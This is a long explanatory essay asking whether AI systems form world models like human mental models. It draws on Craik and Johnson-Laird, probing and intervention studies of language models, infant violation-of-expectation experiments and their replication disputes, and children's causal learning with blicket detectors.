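# Do AI systems form general models of the world like those in human minds?

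## What is a mental model, and how could one tell whether an AI system has one?

A mental model is an internal representation of part of the world that a person can run or inspect to explain, predict and imagine. Someone who pictures a sofa turning on the landing before lifting it is running one. The term "world model" extends the idea to any system, living or artificial. It means an internal structure that mirrors the states and workings of some domain and that the system uses to produce its behaviour. Psychologists have studied mental models for decades, but people began to dispute whether neural networks form anything comparable more recently. The dispute intensified when language models, which developers train mainly to predict the next piece of text, began to give good answers about the things the text describes.

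Good answers alone do not show that an AI system has a mental model, because a network can also reach them with a bag of heuristics, a large collection of narrow rules that together give mostly right answers without one compact model behind them. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* gives several examples from before large language models, including a skin-lesion classifier that treated rulers in photographs as a sign of cancer. Another system learned to play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bats a ball at a wall of bricks. It played very well, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels, a change that a human player would probably not have noticed. Nobody could have told from its score on the original game alone that it lacked a general notion of a paddle.

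### From Craik to Johnson-Laird

The modern idea of a mental model comes from the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he described prediction as one of the most fundamental powers of thought and broke it into three steps. A thinker translates an outside process into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into outside events. In this way, an engineer can find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge.

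Machines already did something similar. Craik's favourite example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies so that their sum follows the water level at a given port. The predictor shares what Craik called a "relation-structure" with the tide, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter for the job, though it looks nothing like a tide. He hypothesised that nerve cells do with patterns of excitation what the predictor does with pulleys. An animal that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head, pick the best and react to situations before they arise.

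Craik's proposal does not restrict models to brains, which is why people who work on AI still quote it. He also expected every model to break down somewhere, because a model is an analogy and must differ at some point from what it represents. A few errors in edge cases therefore do not prove that a system has no model.

*Reasoning about possibilities*, a later article on the psychology of inference, points out that Craik thought reasoning itself ran on verbal rules. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that reasoning also uses models. On his theory, set out in *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010), people who hear a description build a model of each distinct possibility that fits it, and the parts of the model stand in the same relations as the parts of the situation. Suppose a description places A left of B, B left of C, D in front of A, and E in front of C. Most people can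 work out that D is to the left of E by imagining A, B and C in a row, with D and E below the two ends, although no sentence in the description mentions D and E together.

Experiments found no reliable difference in difficulty between this problem and one in which E stands in front of B, even though a rule-following reasoner would need fewer steps to solve the second. Problems do become much harder when the description fits two different layouts, as one would expect if people build layouts. To check a conclusion, people look for a counterexample, a model that fits the description but contradicts the conclusion. They can keep very few models in mind at once. About 75% of Princeton students drew the right conclusion from premises that left two possibilities open, but fewer than 30% did when the premises left five.

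Most of this evidence comes from which tasks people find easy and which they find hard. Psychologists inferred the format of mental models from the pattern of people's errors, and researchers can run the same kind of test on an AI system. If the system is a neural network, they can also examine its internal workings.

### Three definitions of a world model

Researchers have no agreed definition of a world model, which makes it harder to tell whether an AI system has one. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", and commercial usage has broadened it further. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) includes, as one kind of world model, a video generator that produces attractive views of a city without explicitly representing its three-dimensional layout. Research mostly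 uses three narrower definitions.

The most formal definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. If *s* is the current state of the environment, *a* the action taken and *s′* the state that follows, a world model is a learned estimate of *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the action. A policy, by contrast, maps what the system has seen and its goal to a choice of action. A system with a world model can predict the result of a candidate action, feed the predicted state back in, and so compare several imagined futures before it acts. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, stresses that the same model can also serve a new goal, because the way an environment responds to an action does not depend on what the system is trying to achieve.

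This definition specifies what a system must do, but not how. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) object that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences. The program would never be wrong, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

*From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) gives a second definition, in which world models are causal abstractions that preserve the structure of real things and processes. The mathematical term for a structure-preserving map is homomorphism, and the idea is a modern version of Craik's bridge example. Suppose *F* moves the world forward one step from state *s*, *G* moves the model forward one step, and *h* translates states of the world into states of the model, a translation that may discard much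 of the detail. The model preserves the structure of the world's changes if *h*(*F*(*s*)) = *G*(*h*(*s*)), which means that letting the world run and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the model.

Yildirim and Paul distinguish "worldly" knowledge, which draws on a mental model, from "instrumental" knowledge, the ability to do tasks well by whatever means. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the time, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. The change in wording would hardly matter to a person who imagines the objects, so Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded. The test is tiny and GPT-4 is now old, but the result shows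 how a system could have instrumental knowledge without worldly knowledge.

Mitchell gives the most demanding definition, "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work" that capture causes and yield predictions. The tic-tac-toe list doesn't qualify because it isn't compressed. The causal requirement excludes much more, including devices that predict well by reproducing only the outward behavior of a process.

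Because these definitions differ, two researchers may agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it has a world model. A perfect list of next states meets the reinforcement-learning definition but not Mitchell's. An accurate but static internal map of a city would meet only the definition used by Li and colleagues, who require just that a network represent the current state in some non-trivial way.

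### Maps, orreries and simulators

In *Language Models as World Models*, the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas (2024) ranks models by the questions they let a user answer, rather than asking for a yes or no on whether a system has one. He illustrates the ranking with models of the solar system. In Mitchell's retelling, a table of stored answers ranks lowest. An orrery, a clockwork model whose planets go round when someone turns a crank, ranks higher.

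| Kind of model | A question it can settle | A question it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Which planet is the largest? (if someone stored the answer) | Anything that nobody stored, such as how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury |
| Map | How much farther is Saturn from the Sun than Mercury? | Where will Mercury and Earth stand relative to each other tomorrow? |
| Orrery | Given an eclipse today, when will the next one come? | What would the orbits be if Earth and Mars changed places? |
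| Simulator of gravity | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were 5% heavier? | Did Mars ever have life? |

The orrery fails on the swapped planets because its gears reproduce only the actual orbits. Someone would have to work out the new orbits separately and rebuild the machine. The simulator can handle the change because it computes the orbits from the forces, but it takes far more work to set up and run, and it still doesn't model biology.

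Andreas's ranking also shows how much work the user of a model does. A map of the planets doesn't state the distance between Saturn and Mercury, so someone has to measure it. A brain or a network has no obvious user inside it, and Mitchell calls the question of what plays that part "still ill-understood". Andreas judged that the language models of August 2024 fell between the map and the orrery during ordinary text generation, and higher when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps.

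### Looking inside a language model

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that weighs all the earlier items in a sequence when it predicts the next one. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and further arithmetic transforms the result. The network then uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

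Training sets the network's weights, the fixed numbers that control this arithmetic. Developers feed in enormous amounts of text, and at each position an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to raise that token's score slightly. Developers then usually train the network further to follow instructions and solve problems.

No one gives the network a diagram of the situation a text describes during the prediction stage, but Andreas argues that such a diagram would help. Writers describe a world that is in some state and changes by rules, so a good way to predict the next sentence, and perhaps the only fully reliable way, is to work out the state, update it and describe the result. But training rewards the right token however the network arrives at it, and enough narrow prediction rules might work nearly as well, so researchers have to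 check whether a network forms such a diagram.

To look for a mental model, researchers can examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. If a network keeps track of who holds the ball in a story, that information has to be somewhere in the activations, because they change with every word while the weights stay the same.

Researchers use probes to look for a mental model inside a language model. A probe is a small, separate classifier trained to predict one fact from the network's activations. Researchers freeze the network, run it on many texts for which they know the true state of affairs, and record the activations. They train the probe on some of these activations and test it on the rest. The probe is usually a single linear formula, because a more powerful one might work out the state of affairs from the text by itself, and its success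 would then not be evidence about the language model.

Even a simple probe can mislead, because the information it finds may already have been in the input. Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough picture of geography, so finding the positions of cities in a network's activations does not by itself show that the network worked anything out. They propose to call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple probe cannot get the same result from the raw input. They also exclude cases in which the task itself demands the information, such as finding the mood of a review inside a network trained to report it.

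The more serious problem is that a probe may find information that the network never uses. If one half of the activations held a perfect map but every later layer used only the other half, the probe would score perfectly even though the map had no effect on the network's output. With thousands of activations to combine, some linear formula will often pick out a simple fact about the world by luck.

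A failed probe also proves little. Andreas and colleagues found that models could name the chief executives of companies even though a linear formula recovered that relation poorly. The network may store the fact in a more complex form, or its categories may differ from those the probe's designers used.

To find out whether a network uses what a probe has found, researchers intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as it should if the network has the supposed model. Li and colleagues give an example from 2017, in which a network of an older type was trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The activation of a single unit in the network followed the reviewer's mood. When the researchers held that unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. This is much better evidence than the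 correlation alone, because it shows that the unit affects the tone of the text. The unit plainly does not explain the rest of the network's behaviour, since mood alone seldom determines the next letter.

Interventions can also change more than intended. Andreas's group edited a model's activations for the word "fork" so that they would encode a tool for chopping wood. According to the probe, the edited fork also became more likely to have a handle and to be dangerous, which is sensible, but it became more tree-like too. The edit had also introduced associations with things that tend to appear near wood in text, and a researcher who checked only whether the fork could chop wood would have missed this.

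### Six criteria

The phrase "has a model" covers several properties, which the definitions and methods distinguish. Six questions address these properties separately and apply to people as well as machines. A chess player can serve as the example for all six.

1. Does it track states? After hearing ten moves read aloud, the player can say which piece stands on which square.
2. Does it capture how states change? She can say what the board will look like after a given capture.
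3. Does it answer "what if" questions? She can say how the position would differ now if Black had castled five moves ago.
4. Does it get used? If someone persuades her that the bishop is on another square, she chooses a different move.
5. Does it carry over to new tasks? She can play on from an arrangement of pieces that no ordinary game would produce, or judge whether someone else's game was legal.
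6. Does it get revised? When she learns that she has had a rule wrong, she corrects it, and her later predictions change with it.

Andreas's ranking roughly follows the first three questions: a map gives states, an orrery gives their changes, and a simulator gives answers about cases that never occurred. The third question covers two kinds of question, a distinction Oh takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One kind is about an action, such as whether an aspirin would cure a headache. The other is about a past that did not happen, such as whether yesterday's headache would have lasted without the aspirin, and answering it requires more of a model. Interventions address the fourth question, and the Breakout system failed the fifth when its paddle was shifted.

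None of the three definitions includes revising the model, which is what developmental psychologists find most striking in children. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) includes it in the last of its three levels (Predictor, Simulator and Evolver). To reach that level, a system must design experiments, gather evidence and change its model when predictions fail.

Some examples from philosophy suggest that a system could pass such tests and still lack something that people have. *Beyond World Models* (2025) examines three of them and concludes that tracking states and their changes falls short of human understanding. Li and colleagues would rather avoid the word "understand", which they think causes misunderstanding, and ask whether a system has a world model, a question that experiments can answer.

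A system may meet some of the criteria and fail others. An orrery tracks the planets and moves them correctly, but it can't show how they would move if the Sun were heavier, and it can't correct its own gears. The mood unit in the review network tracks one feature of the world and affects the output, but it doesn't represent how moods change. Researchers have found both an internal board and a set of brittle heuristics operating alongside it in Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A model may also operate only in some contexts. Li and colleagues call such a model "local" and speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

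## What do infants expect of objects and of people?

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that young babies have no model of objects they cannot see. When an adult covers an attractive toy with a cloth, a seven-month-old does not try to lift the cloth, although she can lift cloths and grasp toys. Babies begin to search at about nine months. Piaget inferred that for a younger baby, an object stops existing when it goes out of view and exists again when it comes back. If he was right, such a baby fails even the first of the six criteria, because she tracks nothing beyond what she can see.

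His evidence came from babies' actions. To search under a cloth, a baby has to lift the cloth before reaching for the toy, and babies learn to chain actions in this way at about the same age as they start to search. A younger baby might know where the toy is but be unable to search for it. To find out, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, devised a test in which the baby only has to look.

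### The rotating screen

Psychologists study what infants expect using a method called violation of expectation. The experimenter shows a baby the same event repeatedly until the baby loses interest, which is called habituation. The experimenter then shows two new events, one physically possible and the other a trick that looks impossible, and observers time how long the baby looks at each. If the baby looks longer at the impossible event, the experimenter infers that the baby expected something else. AI researchers have since used the method to test systems trained on video.

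In the 1985 experiment, 21 infants with an average age of five months and 12 days watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. Each showing ended when the baby looked away for two seconds. She counted as habituated once her looking time over three showings had dropped to half its starting level, which took about seven showings. An experimenter then placed a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped when it reached the box and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen hid the box and carried on through the full 180 degrees, then swung back to reveal the box intact. The experimenters created the impossible event by switching the lights around a one-way mirror, so that the baby saw a second, identical stage without a box.

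The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event. If they had attended only to the screen's movement, they should have looked longer at the possible one, because its shorter swing was new and they had already watched the 180-degree swing many times. To check whether the infants simply preferred bigger swings, the experimenters showed 22 other infants the same two movements with the box to one side, out of the screen's path. These infants showed no overall preference.

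Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with younger babies and a control condition that had no box.

| Infants | Mean look at the full swing (seconds) | Mean look at the shorter swing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box behind the screen | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ months, box, quick to lose interest | 23.8 | 14.7 |
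| 3½ months, box, slow to lose interest | 23.5 | 27.7 |

The youngest infants as a whole showed no effect. Baillargeon split them into quick and slow habituators after she had seen the pattern in their looking times, which would normally be a reason to doubt the result. But she then tested 24 more babies with a Mr. Potato Head toy in place of the box and found the same difference between quick and slow habituators. The groups were still small, with 9 to 12 infants each, and individual babies varied widely.

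If the infants' long looks mean what Baillargeon thought, the infants meet parts of the first two criteria. They keep track of a state (a box is standing behind the screen) and have some idea how things change (the screen will stop when it reaches the box). In *Young infants' reasoning about the physical and spatial properties of a hidden object*, seven-month-olds also considered the hidden object's height and whether it was soft enough to compress when judging where the screen should stop.

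### Core knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke, who co-wrote the 1985 study, developed the view that babies start with a small set of principles about objects, which she calls core knowledge. The principles are that objects move as connected wholes (cohesion), that they cannot get from one place to another without passing through the space between (continuity), and that two of them cannot occupy the same space (solidity).

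The rotating-screen experiment concerns infants' expectations about solidity. To test cohesion, Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of partly occluded objects in infancy*, showed four-month-olds a rod sliding back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. When the experimenters took the block away, the infants looked longer at two short rods with a gap between them than at one complete rod, which suggests they had seen the two moving ends as parts of one object.

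Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) tested continuity by moving objects behind two narrow screens. In one version an object was visible as it crossed the gap between the screens, and in the other nothing appeared in the gap. Adults who see the second version conclude that there are two objects. Four-month-olds seemed to conclude the same, judging by how long they then looked at displays of one or two objects. But when an object passed behind a single wide screen and came out too soon or too late for its speed, the infants showed no sign of using the timing to decide how many objects there were. Infants' principles about objects seem to be few and rough, and to leave out much of ordinary physics.

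Others have extended the idea beyond objects. Luo, Li and Deng (2025) summarize the literature in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* and list actions, number, space and social relations as further domains. They note that even very isolated cultures share these abilities, which many researchers take as a sign that they are innate, while others think babies learn them early. Baillargeon left the question open in 1987. Babies might be born with the belief that objects persist, or with a way of learning it from a handful of observations, such as seeing their own hands pass in front of things. Looking times at three and a half months cannot show which is right, but the answer matters more for how infants acquired a model than for whether they have one.

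### Surprise or novelty?

An observer can tell from a long look that something has caught a baby's attention, but not what. The psychologist Marshall Haith, an early critic of generous interpretations of such looks, suggested that some of the results might come from artefacts of the procedure or from a brief afterimage of the hidden object. Neither explanation requires the baby to have any belief about objects.

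Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, turned a related worry into algebra. Suppose that a baby looks at any event for some baseline time *L*. Add *CS* if the screen's swing differs from the one she has got used to, and subtract *CS* if it is the same. Do likewise with *CB* for the presence or absence of the box. Finally, add *P* if the event is impossible and subtract *P* if it is possible. After habituation to the empty 180-degree swing, the predictions are:

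- impossible event: *L* − *CS* + *CB* + *P*
- possible event: *L* + *CS* + *CB* − *P*

The difference between them is 2*P* − 2*CS*. It is positive if babies are surprised by impossible events (*P* above zero), as Baillargeon and her co-authors assumed. It is also positive if *P* is zero and *CS* is negative, which would mean that the babies prefer the movement they already know. Babies often prefer familiar things while they are still taking them in, so the original experiment could not show which explanation was right.

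To separate them, Bogartz and his co-authors habituated 36 infants to one of three events, including the impossible one, and then tested every infant on all three events and a short swing with no box. Looking times depended on how each test event related to the one the infant had already seen, and whether the event was impossible made no difference. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen fewer showings beforehand were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as the theory requires.

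This is a serious objection, but it doesn't fit all of Baillargeon's data. By the same algebra, infants should also prefer the familiar swing when neither event has a box, since the difference is then −2*CS*. In that condition, her infants looked slightly longer at the unfamiliar swing (16.2 seconds) than at the familiar one (15.1 seconds). Babies who habituate slowly should also be the most likely to still be taking in the big swing, and so to look longer at the impossible event, but only those who habituated quickly did so. In *Young infants' reasoning about hidden objects*, Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner (2004) dropped the habituation phase, leaving no familiar event to prefer, and four-month-olds still looked longer at impossible events.

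Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) brought much more data to the dispute in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, which pooled 76 published and unpublished studies of 1,899 infants between 3 and 12 months old. They measured the effects of surprise and novelty in the same infants. To measure surprise, they compared the unexpected event with the expected one, and found that infants looked at the unexpected event 2.1 seconds longer (0.29 standard deviations). The expected event was unremarkable but visually new, so they measured novelty by comparing it with the last habituation trial, and found a difference of 1.7 seconds (0.24 standard deviations). Both effects are small, and a single experiment with 20 babies could easily miss or exaggerate them.

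The surprise and novelty effects varied with different factors, which would be unexpected if infants looked longer at impossible events only because of visual change. Babies who had habituated more thoroughly showed a larger novelty effect but no larger surprise effect. The surprise effect was smaller in studies of older infants, whereas age made no difference to the novelty effect. The analysis therefore makes it hard to maintain that infants' looks in general reflect only novelty. However, one of two statistical tests suggested that journals had favoured studies with large surprise effects, so the true surprise effect may be below 0.29. The pooled studies also don't include the rotating-screen experiments, so Bogartz could still be right about those.

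Replication projects have had more mixed results. In ManyBabies, a consortium founded to replicate infant research, dozens of laboratories run the same experiment to an agreed plan. Its first large study, in 2020, confirmed that babies prefer the sing-song speech adults use with them, but the effect was about half as large as earlier work had suggested. After a decade of such projects, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that some findings replicate well and others do not, and that larger samples alone will not overcome the limitations of the methods. *ManyBabies 5* is designed to test when babies switch from preferring the familiar to preferring the new, a switch on which Bogartz's explanation depends.

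Even if infants expect hidden objects to persist, it is less clear that they can use that expectation. Baillargeon argued that they don't search for hidden objects because they cannot yet chain actions together. In *Rethinking infant knowledge*, Munakata and colleagues (1997) taught seven-month-olds the actions needed to retrieve a toy, then put the toy behind either a transparent or an opaque screen. The infants retrieved the toy more often when they could see it, even though the actions were the same in both cases. Much older children have similar trouble. In *Where's the ball?*, Berthier and colleagues (2000) rolled a ball behind a panel with four doors, where it stopped against a wall whose top stuck up above the panel. Most two-year-olds opened the doors more or less at random, although babies a fifth of their age look longer when one solid thing seems to pass through another. Children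 may therefore have knowledge that affects how long they look at something but not where they reach. Similarly, a network could have an accurate internal map that its later layers never use.

### What people are after

Babies also have expectations about people, and the best-known evidence uses the same method. In *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, Woodward (1998) habituated infants to an arm reaching for the same one of two toys, always on the same side. She then swapped the toys' positions. The arm either followed its old path and grasped the other toy, or took a new path to the original toy. The new path was the bigger visual change, but nine-month-olds looked longer when the arm reached for the new toy, as if they cared more about the person's goal than the arm's path. Six-month-olds did the same in a later experiment, and five-month-olds showed a weaker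 version of the effect.

Nine-month-olds did not show the pattern when a rod touched the toys instead of a hand, and six-month-olds did not show it when a mechanical claw grasped the toy. This makes it less likely that infants simply notice which two things end up touching. But they could show the pattern without any idea of what the person wants, if they had learned that hands tend to go back to the same things.

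Toddlers can even work out a goal that they never see anyone achieve. In *Understanding the intentions of others* (1995), Andrew Meltzoff tested 40 children aged 18 months with five objects, one of them a small dumbbell that came apart. Some children watched an adult pull it in two. Others watched the adult try and fail, with a hand slipping off one end each time. Children who had seen only failures produced about four of the five intended acts, as many as those who had seen the adult succeed. Children who had seen neither produced about one. In a second experiment, with 60 children, half watched a mechanical device make the same slipping movements, and 10% of them pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 60% of those who had watched a person.

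These children did what the adult was trying to do, although they had only seen the adult fail. This is close to a pure case of inferring a goal from actions that don't achieve it. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) explored a more modest explanation in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*. Failed attempts draw attention to the relevant parts of a toy, and a curious toddler may then discover what the parts do. In their experiments, children performed about as many target acts after seeing such cues alone as after seeing a failed attempt. The comparison with the mechanical device counts against this as a complete explanation, but toddlers may simply find a person more interesting than a machine.

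Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, tested whether babies also consider why someone does something in a particular way. Babies aged 14 months watched an adult lean forward and switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Thirteen babies saw her do this with her hands free on the table, and another 14 saw her do it while her hands were occupied holding a blanket around her shoulders. A week later, 9 babies in the first group (69%) pressed the lamp with their own heads, compared with only 3 in the second (21%). The researchers suggested that babies who saw free hands assumed she had a reason for using her head, while the others saw no reason to copy her because their own hands were free.

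In *Imitation in Infancy*, Paulus and colleagues (2011) offered a more mundane explanation. A baby who bends down to a lamp has to prop herself up with her hands, so she can match an adult whose hands are on the table more easily than one who is holding a blanket. When the adult's hands were free but not resting on the table, the babies copied the head movement much less. The theory of rational choice doesn't predict that, and the original result is weaker evidence that babies understand an adult's reasons than its fame suggests.

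### Copying steps that serve no purpose

Children often copy steps that do nothing for an action's purpose, which is surprising if they grasp that purpose. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) describes an experiment in which young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children were shown how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing, and then used it at an opening in the front. When the box was opaque, both species copied the whole routine. When it was transparent, so that they could see the first hole led nowhere near the reward, the chimpanzees mostly dropped the useless step, but the children kept copying it.

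Psychologists call this copying of unnecessary actions over-imitation, and it is hard to train away. In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) praised children for pointing out which of an adult's actions were silly, but the children still copied silly actions on a new box, even when they thought the experiment was over and were in a hurry. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children who watch an adult act deliberately assume that each step helps cause the result. On that account, the children's model of the box is wrong because they trust adults more than what they can see.

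But children may have a different purpose in mind from the experimenter's. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, had a puppet take a turn and skip the useless steps. Children objected, and objected more when the adult had presented the routine as the way to play a particular game than as a way to get a result. A child who thinks the task is to follow the routine properly isn't making a mistake about causes when she pokes the stick in the hole. This seems the better explanation of the protests, though it doesn't fully account for the children in a hurry. McGuigan, Makinson and Whiten (2011), in *From over-imitation to super-copying*, found that adults copied useless steps more faithfully than young children did. Copying without regard to purpose is thus poor evidence that a learner lacks any model of how a device works.

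### Helpers and hinderers

The boldest claim about infants' understanding of people was that infants judge them. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below and another pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the baby both characters to see which one the baby would reach for. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the character that had pushed the shape up.

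ManyBabies repeated the test in 37 laboratories on five continents and published the result as *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. The laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, of whom 567 met the conditions for the analysis. Of those who saw a climber with a goal, 49.34% chose the helper, about what chance would give. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down, and 55.85% of infants chose the one that pushed it up, which was not reliably different from chance either. A correction published in 2025 did not change any of the conclusions. The infants watched videos, whereas those in 2007 watched a live show. This may have weakened the preference for the helper, but the effect would have to be very large to explain the drop from 26 out of 28 infants to about half.

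The result weakens the claim that babies in their first year prefer those who help others, and with it the popular idea that people are born with the beginnings of a moral sense. It doesn't affect the evidence that infants expect objects to be solid and continuous, which comes from different experiments and a different measure. It also doesn't show that babies miss the climber's goal, since they might understand it and not care who helps. Woodward's finding about reaching doesn't depend on a preference for helpers, and many of the studies that Kunin and colleagues pooled are about how infants see other people's actions. But a result of 12 out of 12 once seemed about as secure as any in infant research, and the head-touch finding and Baillargeon's 1987 results also came from groups of about a dozen babies.

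## How do children test and revise their models of the world?

Babies may expect objects to be solid from very early on, but children have to learn how a zipper works and that the Earth is round. In the 1980s several psychologists, including Susan Carey, Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, proposed that children acquire such knowledge much as scientists do. Their view, called theory theory, is that a child's understanding of a subject is a causal theory, which the child revises when evidence goes against it.

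Gopnik and Wellman (2012), in *Reconstructing constructivism*, describe such a theory as an abstract, coherent account of causes, which often includes things nobody can see, such as other people's beliefs. A child can use it to predict events and to work out what would happen if someone intervened. Evidence can change even its most general principles. Supporters of core knowledge such as Spelke and Carey have argued that children can revise the principles they start with only once they have language and can reason by analogy, but Gopnik and Wellman think that even newborns have theories they can revise.

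A weakness of the comparison with science was that nobody could explain in computational terms how scientists get from evidence to theories either. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and philosophers including Clark Glymour developed a partial answer, the causal Bayes net. Gopnik (2021), in *Causal Models and Cognitive Development*, recalls suggesting to Glymour in 1989 that children might do something similar. Glymour replied that the systems were designed to do things that humans couldn't.

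### Observing and intervening

A causal Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. Each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Gopnik and Wellman give the example of a woman who sleeps badly after parties at which she drinks wine. Two different diagrams could explain why wine and bad sleep go together. In one, parties lead her to drink, and the wine keeps her awake. In the other, the excitement of a party keeps her awake and separately leads her to drink.

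Suppose the second diagram is right and she goes to a party every other night. She drinks on 80% of party nights and 20% of other nights, and she sleeps badly on 80% of party nights and 20% of other nights. On nights when she happens not to drink, she sleeps badly only 32% of the time, because most of those nights had no party. But if she gives up wine altogether, she will sleep badly 50% of the time, as before. Her decision cuts the arrow from parties to wine, so a sober night no longer indicates that there was no party. Pearl calls cutting the arrow graph surgery. If the first diagram were right, giving up wine would help.

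Someone who had learned only that wine and insomnia go together could predict one from the other but could not tell whether giving up wine would help her sleep. With a causal net, she could do both, and could also work out what would have happened if she had stopped drinking years ago. A child who has a causal net therefore meets the second and third criteria for a model, at least for the events in the diagram.

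The woman can also reason in reverse, holding parties constant and varying the wine to find out which diagram is right. Bayes' rule gives the general method. A diagram's probability given the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of that evidence if the diagram is right.

### The blicket detector

To test whether children reason this way, Gopnik and her colleagues used the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it. The experimenter calls these blocks blickets, and they look no different from the others. Suppose a child sees blocks A and B activate the detector together and wants to know whether B is a blicket.

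Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues (2011), in *Bayes and blickets*, start from two assumptions. Each block has the same chance *p* of being a blicket, whatever the other blocks are, and the machine starts if and only if at least one blicket is on it. Before the demonstration there are four possibilities:

- neither block is a blicket: (1 − *p*)²
- only A is: *p*(1 − *p*)
- only B is: *p*(1 − *p*)
- both are: *p*²

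The demonstration rules out the first possibility. The probabilities of the other three add up to *p*(2 − *p*), and dividing each by this total makes them sum to one again. The two possibilities in which B is a blicket had a combined probability of *p*, so the probability that B is a blicket is now *p*/[*p*(2 − *p*)], or 1/(2 − *p*).

If A then starts the machine alone, the possibilities "only A" and "both" remain. Their probabilities add up to *p*, and B is a blicket only in the second, so the chance that B is a blicket is *p*²/*p* = *p*, the same as at the start. If A alone fails to start the machine, only the possibility "only B" remains. The table gives B's chances for *p* = 1/2 and for two other values used below.

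| What the child has seen | Chance that B is a blicket | *p* = 1/2 | *p* = 1/6 | *p* = 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | *p* | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| A and B start the machine together | 1/(2 − *p*) | 67% | 55% | 86% |
| Then A alone starts it | *p* | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| Or A alone fails to start it | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

B's chance changes in the last two rows even though nobody has touched B. The simplest theories of learning by association cannot explain this, because in them the link between a block and the music changes only when the block is on the machine.

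Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik (2004) ran the experiment with three- and four-year-olds. The children said that B was a blicket when A alone failed, and often said that it was not when A alone worked. With *p* = 1/2, they should have been equally likely to give either answer in the second case. Tenenbaum and Griffiths, in *Theory-Based Causal Inference*, point out that the model fits the children's answers only if the children assume that blickets are fairly rare.

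To test this, the experimenters first showed children 12 blocks, either 2 or 10 of which started the machine, and then repeated the demonstration with A and B. Nearly all the children called A a blicket in both conditions. Four-year-olds were unlikely to call B a blicket when blickets were rare and likely to when they were common, matching the predictions in the last two columns. Three-year-olds didn't make this distinction. Sobel and Munro, in *When Mr. Blicket Wants It, Children are Bayesian*, suggest that three-year-olds reason the same way but don't yet know enough about how such machines work.

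The four-year-olds could also have used a shortcut, deducing whatever was certain and guessing the rest from how common blickets are. To test this, Griffiths and colleagues taught 16 four-year-olds that blickets were rare, then showed them only ambiguous evidence. Blocks A and B started the machine together, and then A and C did. With *p* = 1/6, the model gives A an 88% chance of being a blicket, and B and C 27% each. The children called A a blicket more often than B and C. They were also less willing to call B and C blickets than another pair, X and Y, that had started the machine together just once. The shortcut can't explain these differences, because none of these blocks could be identified with certainty. But the children called X and Y blickets 87% of the time, compared with the model's 55%. College students were much closer to the model, and in the two-block task the ratings of 60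 students had a correlation of 0.97 with its predictions.

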